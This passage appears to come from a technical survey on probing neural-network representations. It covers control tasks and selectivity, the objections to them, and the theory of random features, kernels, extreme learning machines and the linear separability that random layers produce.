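On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe scored only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, and the multilayer probe scored slightly higher on the untrained network. But scores on the control task were about 10 points higher on the untrained network, which suggests that word identity was easier to read there. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on ELMo's second layer cannot rely on word identity as much, and must therefore use properties that emerged in training.

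The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A control accuracy of 65.2% means that a linear probe on the second layer can still recognise many words, and identifying a word's part of speech requires less detail than identifying the word itself. The untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity does not show that the layers under study learned anything. Real tags are easier to learn than random ones because words with similar spelling and use tend to have the same tag, and ELMo's trained embeddings already give such words similar representations.

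### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single label, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They argued that this makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. The ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in the training set and guesses the most common label for unknown words.

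They also asked why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning words is part of knowing a language. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. In their view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, and a weak probe underestimates it.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that the multilayer probe often labelled names ending in *s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. The linear probe did this less often, and they suspected that the multilayer probe was combining separate cues that the network itself did not combine. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead. Neither side has much evidence on this point, because Hewitt and Liang inspected the errors qualitatively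 and the probes' overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

The triviality of control tasks is less of a problem than it sounds. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what score a probe could get from a lookup table, and a task that a lookup table solves is a reasonable way to find out. Memorisation is not a fault in itself, but if a probe can store the right answer for nearly every test word, its held-out accuracy does not show that it found a general feature of nouns or verbs. In Pimentel and colleagues' English results, a probe given only the identity of a word removed about 82% of the uncertainty about its part of speech. The objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose probes. A probe may have high selectivity because it is too weak to memorise, which is no advantage if the information is there but hard to read.

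Another objection is to Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this claim on GPT-2, a transformer language model, with its trained weights and with all of its weights random. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe, and a prompting method that trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the text so that the language model itself outputs the label.

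| Method | Trained GPT-2: part of speech | Trained GPT-2: control | Untrained GPT-2: part of speech | Untrained GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the trained model, prompting had the highest control accuracy and therefore the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it was the method most prone to learning the task by itself. But on the untrained network it scored only 13.14% on part of speech, compared with 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag, so by this measure it learned the least by itself. Control accuracy also fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

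The finding shows that control accuracy is not a fixed property of the probe, which Hewitt and Liang's own data had already shown. Their linear probe's control accuracy ranged from 65.2% to 75.7% across three representations, and their argument about ELMo's second layer relied on that difference. To solve a control task, a probe must recognise which word a vector came from and store a random label for that word. The representation affects how easy it is to recognise the word, but the labels are stored only in the probe.

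Selectivity is more straightforward to compare between two probes on the same activations than between two networks, because a low control score for a network may only mean that words are hard to recognise from its activations. Selectivity is also not the share of a score that comes from real generalisation, because it can be negative. On the dependency task, the bilinear probe's selectivity on the untrained recurrent network was −4.3.

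On untrained GPT-2, the linear probe scored far above chance on part of speech but only 3 points higher than on random word labels, so memorising each word's label could account for nearly all of its success. Its scores were also far below the 96.3% on the untrained recurrent network, no doubt partly because that network had kept trained embeddings and GPT-2 had not.

### Removing the repetition

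Researchers can also split the data so that no word appears in both the training and test sets. The best possible score on a control task is then chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, splits its data this way and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary.

Splitting by word keeps exact repeats out of the test set, but not similar words. A probe fitted on "walked" may do well on "talked" if their embeddings are similar. In a trained network, such similarity may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. In an untrained network with an arbitrary vector for each token, a new word made of new tokens has no systematic similarity to the training words, so the probe could use only the word's position and the words around it.

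Sequences of tokens repeat too. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probe for the statistics of two- and three-token sequences, and for these their control tasks assign a random value to each distinct pair or triple. A different problem arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

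The study therefore uses two controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one.

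## Random features, random kitchen sinks and extreme learning machines

Machine-learning researchers have long used random layers and trained only a linear readout on top of them. A linear probe on an untrained network follows the same procedure, so the theory of these methods applies to it. Unlike Cover's theorem, that theory covers how well the readout predicts new examples and which targets it predicts well.

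### The random-feature model

A random-feature model turns an input *x* into *K* numbers,

*h*ₖ(*x*) = σ(*w*ₖ·*x*),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and each weight vector *w*ₖ is a random draw from a distribution *p*. The model's prediction is the weighted sum *a*₁*h*₁(*x*) + … + *a*_K*h*_K(*x*), and fitting changes only the weights *a*. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, obtain this model from a network with one hidden layer and fit the readout by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

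An untrained network with one hidden layer and a linear probe on that layer is exactly this model. In a deeper untrained network, the input passes through other random layers before it reaches the probed one, which changes the features but not the procedure. A block-randomised network also fits the definition if we treat its trained embeddings as the input.

### XOR from three random units

XOR is the smallest target that shows what the random layer adds, since a linear probe on the two inputs cannot compute it. Suppose a random draw gives three ReLU units the weights (1, −0.5), (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2), rounded to keep the arithmetic simple. Fitting a probe to their outputs gives readout weights of 2.5, 1.875 and −2.5 and a zero offset.

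| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The probe output equals XOR on all four inputs, though nobody chose the units for this target. Units 1 and 2 alone would not be enough, because they map (1,1) to the midpoint between the images of (0,1) and (1,0), and no line can separate a midpoint from both endpoints.

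When weights are drawn from a symmetric bell curve, about half of the random units are useful here. A unit with two positive weights never reaches the flat part of the ReLU on these inputs, so it acts as a linear function, and a unit with two negative weights always outputs zero. Each case has a probability of one quarter. Counting the combinations of units that fail shows that a probe on ten random units can compute XOR in about 99.6% of draws.

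XOR has only four possible inputs, so the probe never has to handle a new one. For other targets, we need to know what a fitted probe does between and beyond its training examples.

### Why inner products determine the predictions

Consider a probe that someone fits by ridge regression to *N* examples. Its weight vector *a* must be a weighted sum of the training activations, *a* = *c*₁*h*(*x*₁) + … + *c*_N*h*(*x*_N). Any part of *a* perpendicular to all the training activations would leave every training prediction unchanged and only increase the penalty, so the best solution has no such part. The prediction for a new input *y* is therefore

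*a*·*h*(*y*) = *c*₁ *h*(*x*₁)·*h*(*y*) + … + *c*_N *h*(*x*_N)·*h*(*y*).

This is a weighted sum over the training examples, in which the inner product *h*(*xᵢ*)·*h*(*y*) measures how similar the new input *y* is to example *i*. The coefficients *c* depend only on the training labels, the penalty and the inner products between training examples. Two layers with the same inner products therefore give the same predictions, even if their individual units are completely different.

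A kernel gives the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features. Each unit in a random layer adds one random term to that inner product, so dividing by the width gives an average over the units. In a wide layer, this is close to the average over all possible draws of the weights, which has a simple formula for several common choices of the activation σ and the weight distribution *p*.

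### Random Fourier features

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) started with a kernel and looked for random features whose inner products approximate it. They wanted a faster method because exact kernel methods compute the similarity of every pair of training examples, which becomes very slow with hundreds of thousands of examples.

One of their feature maps is *h*(*x*) = √2 cos(*ω*·*x* + *b*). Each coordinate of *ω* comes from a standard normal distribution, and *b* is uniform between 0 and 2π. For two inputs *x* and *y*, a standard identity for the product of two cosines gives

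*h*(*x*)*h*(*y*) = cos(*ω*·(*x* − *y*)) + cos(*ω*·(*x* + *y*) + 2*b*).

Averaging over *b* removes the last term, because 2*b* sweeps evenly through whole turns. In the remaining term, *ω*·(*x* − *y*) is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance ‖*x* − *y*‖². The average cosine of such a variable with variance *s*² is exp(−*s*²/2). The average product is therefore

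exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2),

which is the Gaussian kernel. It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The same method works for other kernels. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of *x* − *y* is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. Scaled to total 1, that measure is a probability distribution from which we can draw *ω*. For example, drawing each coordinate of *ω* independently from a standard Cauchy distribution gives the kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖₁), where ‖*x* − *y*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

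The scale of the weights therefore has a large effect on similarity. With standard normal frequencies, two inputs at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61. Multiplying all the frequencies by ten reduces it to e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. If the training examples were at least that far apart, each would resemble only itself, and the probe could fit any labels but could not generalize to new inputs that far from the training data.

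### How the error falls with the number of features

A finite layer only approximates the kernel. Rahimi and Recht's main algorithm uses a cosine and a sine feature for each frequency *ω*. The product of the cosines for inputs *x* and *y* plus the product of the sines is exactly cos(*ω*·(*x* − *y*)). With *K* frequencies, the estimate is an average of *K* independent numbers between −1 and 1, so its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. For two inputs at distance 1, the standard deviation is about 0.045 with 100 frequencies and 0.014 with 1,000.

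Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on averages of bounded random numbers, limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−*K*ε²/2).

About 1,060 frequencies are enough to keep the error for one pair of inputs below 0.1 with 99% probability, but a probe needs accurate similarities for many pairs at once. A thousand examples form 499,500 pairs, and adding up their failure probabilities shows that about 3,700 frequencies are enough to keep every pair's error below 0.1 with the same probability. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

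Rahimi and Recht also proved a bound that holds simultaneously for every pair of points in a bounded region. It requires a number of features proportional to *d*/ε² times a logarithmic factor, where *d* is the input dimension and ε is the error. This worst-case bound is very conservative. For 784-pixel images with values between 0 and 1, it requires roughly nine million frequencies to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 99% probability.

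In their experiments, Rahimi and Recht used between 300 and 5,000 random features on four of the five datasets. They fitted ridge regression to these features and compared its test error with that of an exact support vector machine, the standard kernel method of the time. They also tried random binning features, which lay randomly shifted grids over the input space and record which cell each input falls into.

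| Dataset | Training examples | *K* (Fourier) | Fourier features | Random binning | Exact kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (regression) | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 5.3% | 11% |
| Census (regression) | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| Adult (classification) | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Forest Cover (classification) | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

On three datasets, a few hundred random features did about as well as the exact method or better. On Forest Cover, 5,000 Fourier features had five times the exact method's error. Rahimi and Recht attributed this to the task, which favours memorising many local details. Random binning preserves these details, while the smooth cosines of Fourier features blur them. Random binning did much better on the same data, so width alone did not make the random layer good.

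### Random kitchen sinks

An accurate kernel does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Rahimi and Recht addressed prediction error directly in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008). They considered any random features with values between −1 and 1, whether or not they correspond to a familiar kernel. Their procedure draws *K* parameter vectors *w*ₖ from *p*, computes the features φ(*x*; *w*ₖ), and fits the readout weights to *N* labelled examples, limiting each weight to at most *C*/*K* in absolute value.

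Their theorem compares the fitted readout with the best function in a certain class, on new data from the same source as the training data. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap in expected loss is at most a constant times

(1/√*N* + 1/√*K*) · *LC* · √(log(1/δ)).

Here *L* limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The class contains every function of the form

*f*(*x*) = ∫ α(*w*) φ(*x*; *w*) d*w*, with |α(*w*)| ≤ *C p*(*w*) for all *w*.

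So *f* may put a large weight on a feature only if *p* is reasonably likely to draw that feature.

The 1/√*K* term arises because the number of random features is finite. A sum that gives each feature φ(*x*; *w*ₖ) the weight α(*w*ₖ)/(*K p*(*w*ₖ)) approximates *f*. Dividing by *p*(*w*ₖ) corrects for some features being drawn more often than others, so the sum equals *f* on average. Before dividing by *K*, each term is at most *C* in size, and an average of *K* independent terms of that size typically differs from its mean by about *C*/√*K*. Good readout weights therefore exist for nearly every random draw.

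The 1/√*N* term arises because the weights must be learned from data. The limit on the weights ensures that no prediction exceeds *C* and that the training loss is within about *LC*/√*N* of the expected loss on new data for all permitted readouts at once. This term does not depend on the number of features, so a very wide layer need not overfit as long as the weights stay small. Cover's theorem gives no such guarantee because it counts all hyperplanes, regardless of the size of their weights.

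In practice, Rahimi and Recht did not enforce the limit on the weights. On the Adult dataset, they found that the largest fitted weight still shrank in proportion to 1/*K*, as the theorem requires. They checked this on one dataset, and it might well not hold for a probe fitted to noisy labels.

The constant *C* captures most of what matters about a given target. Suppose the input is a single number *x* and the features are cos(*wx*), with frequencies *w* drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the target is an equal mixture of cosines with frequencies between 0 and 1, the density of *p* is at least 0.24 over that range, so *C* is about 4. If the frequencies lie between 5 and 6, the density falls as low as 6 × 10⁻⁹, and *C* is about 160 million. Only one draw in 3.5 million lands in that range, so a layer of a thousand units would almost never contain a useful one. Drawing larger weights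 would make this target easier to approximate.

The theorem also bounds the readout's error only relative to that of the best function in the class. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, even the best function does no better than guessing, so a probe that performs at chance is consistent with the theorem.

The paper opens with a story in which Marvin Minsky asks the novice Sussman why his neural network is randomly wired, and Sussman answers that he does not want it to have any preconceptions. Minsky then closes his eyes and says he is doing so that the room will be empty. In the theorem, the preconceptions are the distribution *p* and the function φ, which together determine which targets have a small *C*.

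In *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017) proved a similar bound in terms of kernels. Their bound replaces *C* with a norm, the root mean square of α(*w*)/*p*(*w*) over draws from *p*. This norm is never larger than the maximum, so the bound covers more functions. For bounded features, once the number of features is proportional to the number of examples, the error terms are within a constant factor of those for the exact kernel, so extra width can improve the bound by at most a constant factor.

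Rahimi and Recht tested kitchen sinks with crude features, each of which checked whether a randomly chosen input coordinate was above a random threshold. They compared these with AdaBoost, an established method that selects such checks carefully, on three classification problems with up to about a thousand features. Kitchen sinks needed more features to reach the same accuracy, but they ended up almost as accurate and took between a tenth and a thousandth of the time. The same distribution *p* worked on all three problems after they rescaled each input coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.

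### Extreme learning machines

Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, proposed the same architecture but justified it differently. Their theorem concerns *N* distinct examples and a network with *N* hidden units, an infinitely differentiable activation function, and random weights and offsets drawn from any continuous distribution. Let *H* be the matrix whose entry in row *j* and column *i* is the output of hidden unit *i* on example *j*. With probability 1, *H* is invertible, so some readout reproduces all *N* targets exactly.

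In the proof, Huang and colleagues consider one column of *H*, which lists one unit's outputs on all the examples. As the unit's offset varies, this column traces a curve in *N*-dimensional space. They argue that the curve cannot stay within any smaller subspace, because differentiating repeatedly would give more equations than unknown coefficients. So *N* random columns should span the whole space.

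The theorem is too broad as stated. The function σ(*z*) = *z* is infinitely differentiable, but a layer with this activation is linear, so the rank of *H* cannot exceed the input dimension plus one. The proof fails because infinitely many equations can still be redundant. For example, changing the offset of a sine unit with fixed input weights moves its column only within a two-dimensional subspace. The conclusion is still correct for sigmoid units, the standard choice at the time, and Huang and colleagues note that Tamura and Tateishi had already proved that case. The conclusion does not hold for ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. With one example and one ReLU unit without an offset, the output is zero half the time, and then no readout weight can produce a non-zero target.

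Even where it holds, the theorem, like Cover's, does not establish how well the fit generalizes to new data. It allows arbitrary targets, so it applies equally to true labels and random ones.

Huang and colleagues relied on small weights to argue that their networks should predict well on new data as well as fit the training data. Their algorithm computes the readout in one step with the pseudo-inverse of *H*, which gives the smallest weights among the readouts that minimize training error. They cited Peter Bartlett's result that networks with small training error tend to predict better when their weights are smaller. But the smallest weights that fit the data can still be large. Even coin-toss labels have a smallest-weight solution, and it predicts new labels no better than chance. Prediction depends on how large the weights have to be for the target, which is the quantity that *C* limits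 in the kitchen sinks theorem.

In practice, extreme learning machines use far fewer hidden units than examples. Huang and colleagues' second theorem addresses this case, stating that for any error tolerance, some number of units up to the number of examples, *N*, is enough. Since *N* itself satisfies this condition, the theorem does not show that fewer units are enough.

The name "extreme learning machine" caused a dispute over credit. Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin had described networks with random hidden weights and a fitted output layer in 1992, and Pao, Park and Sobajic had studied a version with direct connections from the input to the output in 1994. Critics argued in print from 2008 that it was a new name for existing methods. Huang replied that the earlier networks differed in details, such as the output offset in Schmidt's and the direct connections in Pao's, and that his theory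 covered many more types of hidden unit.

The critics have the better case on the basic algorithm, and the idea is older than any of these papers. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* traces it to the perceptrons of the early 1960s, whose bottom layer was made of randomly connected "associator units". For probing, the differences are minor. A standard linear probe has an offset, so it is closest to Schmidt's version. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) treats random Fourier features, kitchen sinks and extreme learning machines together, as random linear maps followed by a nonlinear function.

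### The kernel of a random ReLU layer

Most networks that people probe use ReLU or similar functions, not cosines. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the average kernel for this case. They define it for weights *w* from a standard normal distribution as

*k*(*x*, *y*) = 2 E[ReLU(*w*·*x*) ReLU(*w*·*y*)],

where E is the average over *w*. The factor 2 makes up for the fact that each unit is zero on half of all inputs.

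Cho and Saul evaluate the average with a series of integrals, but there is a shorter way. Only the part of *w* in the plane through *x*, *y* and the origin affects the result. Let *x* and *y* have length 1 and an angle θ between them, and write this part of *w* as a vector of length *r* at an angle ψ from *x*. Then *w*·*x* = *r* cos ψ and *w*·*y* = *r* cos(ψ − θ). Both are positive only when ψ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. The direction ψ is uniform over the full circle and independent of *r*, and the average of *r*² is 2, so

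*k* = 2 · 2 · (1/2π) ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ,

with the integral taken over that range. Since cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) = ½[cos θ + cos(2ψ − θ)], the integral equals ½[(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]. For inputs of any length, the result is

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (1/π) ‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

This is the arc-cosine kernel, so called because θ is the arc cosine of the cosine similarity between the inputs.

For example, take the unit vectors *x* = (1, 0) and *y* = (0.5, 0.866), which are at an angle θ of 60 degrees, or π/3. Then sin θ = 0.866 and (π − θ) cos θ = 2.094 × 0.5 = 1.047. The sum is 1.913, and dividing by π gives 0.609. The inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the random layer makes them more similar. For perpendicular inputs, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.318. For opposite inputs, it rises from −1 to 0, because no unit without an offset responds to both.

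The formula also shows why the layer helps a linear probe. On the raw inputs, the probe uses the similarity cos θ, so it can represent only linear functions. The arc-cosine kernel is a nonlinear function of cos θ and corresponds to a much larger space of functions, including the products of input coordinates needed for XOR.

Cho and Saul tested the kernel with support vector machines on two tasks designed to favour deep networks. The tasks were to decide whether a rectangle in an image was wider than it was tall and whether a white region was convex. Cho and Saul tried several activation functions and one to six layers. On the rectangles, test error ranged from 22.36% to 25.64%, compared with 24.04% for a Gaussian kernel and 22.50% for a trained deep belief network, a leading type of deep network at the time. On the convex regions, it ranged from 17.15% to 20.51%, compared with 19.13% for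 the Gaussian kernel and 18.63% for the deep belief network.

In effect, these are the scores of readouts on infinitely wide untrained networks, and the best are slightly better than those of networks with trained layers. However, picking the best of many versions by test score overstates the method's performance. Cho and Saul also report that it compared poorly with deep networks on problems with more than two classes.

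### Composing kernels with depth

The one-layer result extends to deeper networks because the kernel of a ReLU layer depends only on the lengths of its inputs and the angle between them. A wide first layer maps inputs at angle θ to activations at a new angle, and the formula gives the cosine of that angle. The same formula then applies to the second layer, with the new angle in place of θ. Cho and Saul wrote this as a recursion over layers. The table shows the cosine similarity after each random ReLU layer, in the limit of large width and without offsets.

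| | Inputs at 60° | Inputs at 90° | Inputs at 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| After 1 layer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| After 2 layers | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| After 3 layers | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

All similarities drift towards 1. After ten layers, even perpendicular inputs have a similarity of about 0.87. Different inputs stay distinct, but the differences between them shrink with depth, so a probe on a late layer needs larger weights or more data. Adding random layers of this kind may therefore make probing harder. Transformers have connections that carry each block's input past the block, which slow the drift, so these numbers do not apply to them directly.

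Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, extended the recursion to many architectures. For each activation function σ, they define a dual function

σ̂(ρ) = E[σ(*X*)σ(*Y*)],

where *X* and *Y* are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. For a ReLU scaled by √2, the dual is the arc-cosine formula with cos θ = ρ. They then describe an architecture as a graph of units. The kernel at each unit is σ̂ applied to the average of the kernels at the units that feed into it. In a plain network in which every layer connects to the whole of the next, this amounts to applying one dual function after another. In other architectures, the graph controls which parts of the input the network compares.

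They also proved that, for ReLU networks with random initial weights, the width needed to match the kernel's similarity for a pair of inputs to within ε grows as depth²/ε², ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

A further theorem covers the functions a linear readout can compute when all the other weights keep their random initial values, as in a probe on an untrained network. With enough width, a readout can approximate every function of moderate norm in the kernel's space. Conversely, for any readout with moderate weights, some function in that space with a norm at most √2 times larger approximates it. So a probe on a wide untrained network can do about as much as the kernel and no more, unless its weights are very large. The width in this theorem grows as 1/ε⁴ and as the fourth power of the norm, which Daniely and colleagues describe as rather large. There are sharper results for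 the narrower question of how wide a layer has to be to separate two particular classes.

The kernel viewpoint goes back to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s on neural networks with random weights, according to *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The same paper cautions that static random weights may not fully explain the success of neural networks, because weights change during training. This is a serious limitation for a theory of trained networks, but an untrained network does have static random weights.

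Depth can also reduce the number of random features a readout needs. *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (2025) builds deep kernels by repeatedly averaging over random weights and draws random features only from the outermost kernel. For certain targets that are compositions of simpler functions, the readout needs much smaller coefficients than with a single layer, and therefore fewer features.

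The architecture strongly affects which targets are easy. Daniely and colleagues compare two kinds of network on inputs that consist of *n* values of +1 or −1. In a fully connected network of any depth, every function with a norm of at most *n* is within about 1/√*n* of a polynomial of degree two. A network with a convolutional layer, in which each unit receives only *q* neighbouring values, needs a norm of only about √*n* to represent an average of arbitrary functions of *q* neighbours. Those functions can be far more complicated than quadratics. Alain and Bengio's digit classifier was convolutional, and the strokes that distinguish digits are local patterns, which may partly explain why their probes did so well before the network was trained.

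## How wide a random layer must be to separate two classes

Cover's theorem applies to a finite set of points, but a probe must also classify new inputs at test time. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* when a random network makes two classes linearly separable, even if each class contains infinitely many inputs.

### Separated classes and margins

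Two classes are δ-separated if every input in one is at least δ away from every input in the other. This rules out inputs that could belong to either class, but the classes can still have complicated shapes, such as nested rings. The theorems also assume that all inputs lie within a distance *R* of the origin.

The margin measures how far the random layer's activations lie from a hyperplane that separates the two classes. Let *F*(*x*) be the activations for input *x*, and let the probe have a unit weight vector *u* and an offset τ. The classes are linearly separable with margin μ if *u*·*F*(*x*) + τ is at least μ for every *x* in one class and at most −μ for every *x* in the other.

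If such a hyperplane exists, some probe has perfect held-out accuracy. The margin μ matters because the fitting procedure still has to find a good probe from a limited training set. For a probe that maximises the margin on its training data, a standard bound on the number of examples needed grows as (R/μ)², where R is the length of the longest activation vector.

### One random ReLU layer

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, proved that one random ReLU layer is enough. In one version of their theorem, each unit's weight vector points in a random direction and has length 1, and each offset is uniform between −λ and λ, with λ at least *R*. If the two classes contain *N* points in total, in *d* dimensions, the layer makes them linearly separable with probability at least 1 − η when its width is at least

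log(*N*/η)/*p*, where *p* = *R*/(8(*d* − 1)λ) · (δ²/8*R*²)^*d*.

The required width depends on the number of points only through its logarithm, but it grows exponentially with the dimension. Two points within a distance *R* of the origin are at most 2*R* apart, so δ²/8*R*² is at most ½, and the required width at least doubles with each extra dimension. For 100 points with *R* = λ = 1, δ = 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the theorem requires about 4.8 million units in three dimensions and about 7 × 10¹⁷ in ten.

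The proof sorts the points by their distance from the origin, farthest first. For any point *x*, the points of the other class that are no farther from the origin than *x* are also at least δ away from it, so there is a gap of at least δ²/(2*R*) between *x* and those points in the direction of *x*. A hyperplane through the gap defines a ReLU unit that is positive at *x* and zero at all those points.

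Suppose the layer has one such unit for every point. Ghosal and colleagues choose the readout weights in order, from the innermost point outwards. At a given point *x*, the units for farther points of the other class output zero, and those for farther points of the same class push the prediction the right way. Units for nearer points may push it the wrong way, but their weights are already fixed, so the weight on *x*'s own unit can be set large enough to outweigh them.

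A random unit fits a given point in this way with probability at least *p*. This probability is tiny in high dimensions because a random direction is rarely close to a given one. With enough units, every point probably has a suitable one, and the readout can give the other units zero weight.

The weights can grow by a large factor at each step, so the guaranteed margin is extremely small. In the three-dimensional example it is below 10⁻²²⁹. The true margin may be far larger, but the guaranteed one is too small to give a useful bound on how many examples a probe would need.

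To handle infinite classes, the proof covers both classes with small balls and separates the centres. Each ball's radius may be up to a constant times the square of the distance from its centre to the other class's centres. The smallest number of balls that works is called the mutual complexity of the two classes, and it replaces *N* in the theorem. Like *N*, it has little effect on the required width but appears as an exponent in the margin.

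### Measuring the size of a class

The dimension *d* is a crude measure of how complicated a class is, because the data may occupy a small part of the input space. Dirksen and colleagues use two finer measures. The covering number of a class is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Its Gaussian mean width is

*w*(*X*) = E[ max over *x* in *X* of *g*·*x* ],

where *g* is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. It measures how far the class extends in a typical random direction. A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a mean width of about √784 = 28, while a million points inside that ball have a mean width of at most about 5.3. For a slice of the ball that spans only *r* dimensions, it is about √*r*.

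Dirksen and colleagues' theorem is for two random ReLU layers with normally distributed weights and random offsets, again between −λ and λ. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The width of the second layer must be at least a moderate factor times

exp( *C* (α² + λ²) λ⁶ δ⁻⁸ log(λ/δ) ),

where α is the sum of the two classes' mean widths and *C* is an unspecified constant. If the classes fill the ball, α² is proportional to *d* and the width is exponential in the dimension. If the classes are finite sets, α² is proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, so the width grows as a power of that number. If the classes are collections of balls of radius *r*, the exponent contains *r*²*d*, so the balls must have a radius of about 1/√*d* or less to avoid exponential growth.

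In the first layer, a random hyperplane has a probability of order δ/λ of separating any given pair of points from opposite classes. If the layer is wide enough, then for each point *c* in the first class, the sum of all the units that output zero at *c* is positive at every point of the second class. Since this sum is zero at *c*, a hyperplane can separate *c* from the whole second class, though the hyperplane is different for each *c*.

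The second layer replaces these many hyperplanes with one that separates the two classes. With enough random units, some will be positive on a small region around *c* and zero on the entire second class. Adding up such units for all the regions gives a score that is positive on the first class and zero on the second. This step needs many units because a single random hyperplane must separate a region from a whole class, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the square of the mean width.

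The random offsets are essential. A ReLU network without offsets doubles its activations when its input doubles. So if *x* and 3*x* are in one class and 2*x* is in the other, the activations for 2*x* lie on a straight line between those for *x* and 3*x*, and no linear probe can separate the classes at any width or depth. Many networks start training with all offsets at zero, so the theorems do not cover them directly.

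Ghosal and colleagues also proved a version of their one-layer theorem in which the exponent is *k* = *C*(32*R*/δ²)²(*w*² + *R*²) instead of *d*, where *w* is a mean width computed from the two classes and the differences between them. They present it as a solution to the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of required resources with dimension. It avoids that growth only if the mean width stays small as the dimension grows, because *w*² is proportional to *d* for classes that fill a ball. The constants are also large enough that, with *R* = 1 and δ = 0.5, *k* is at least 16,384*C*. Unless *C* is small, the original bound is therefore better for all but very high-dimensional inputs.

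### Classes on low-dimensional subspaces

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, obtained a much smaller width by assuming more about the data. They assume that each of the two classes fills a flat subspace of dimension *r* through the origin, and that the subspaces meet only at the origin. Each class then has intrinsic dimension *r*, meaning that *r* coordinates are needed to describe its points, however many coordinates the points come with. A sheet of paper in a room, for example, has intrinsic dimension two. The random layer has normally distributed weights and no offsets, and its units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

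Under these assumptions, one random layer makes the classes linearly separable with high probability if its width is at least of order

(*r*³/sin²θ) · log *r*,

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The number of input coordinates does not appear. In the proof, the readout gives a unit a weight of +1 if its weight vector has a longer projection onto the first subspace, and −1 if it has a longer projection onto the second. Each unit then favours the correct class slightly on average, and the width must be large enough for this small advantage to exceed the random variation.

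The assumptions make the target easy for this layer because a weighted sum of squared units is a quadratic function of the input, and the sign of a quadratic function can distinguish the two subspaces. If *x* = *a* + *b*, with *a* in the first subspace and *b* in the second, one such function is ‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖², which is positive on the first subspace and negative on the second, except at the origin.

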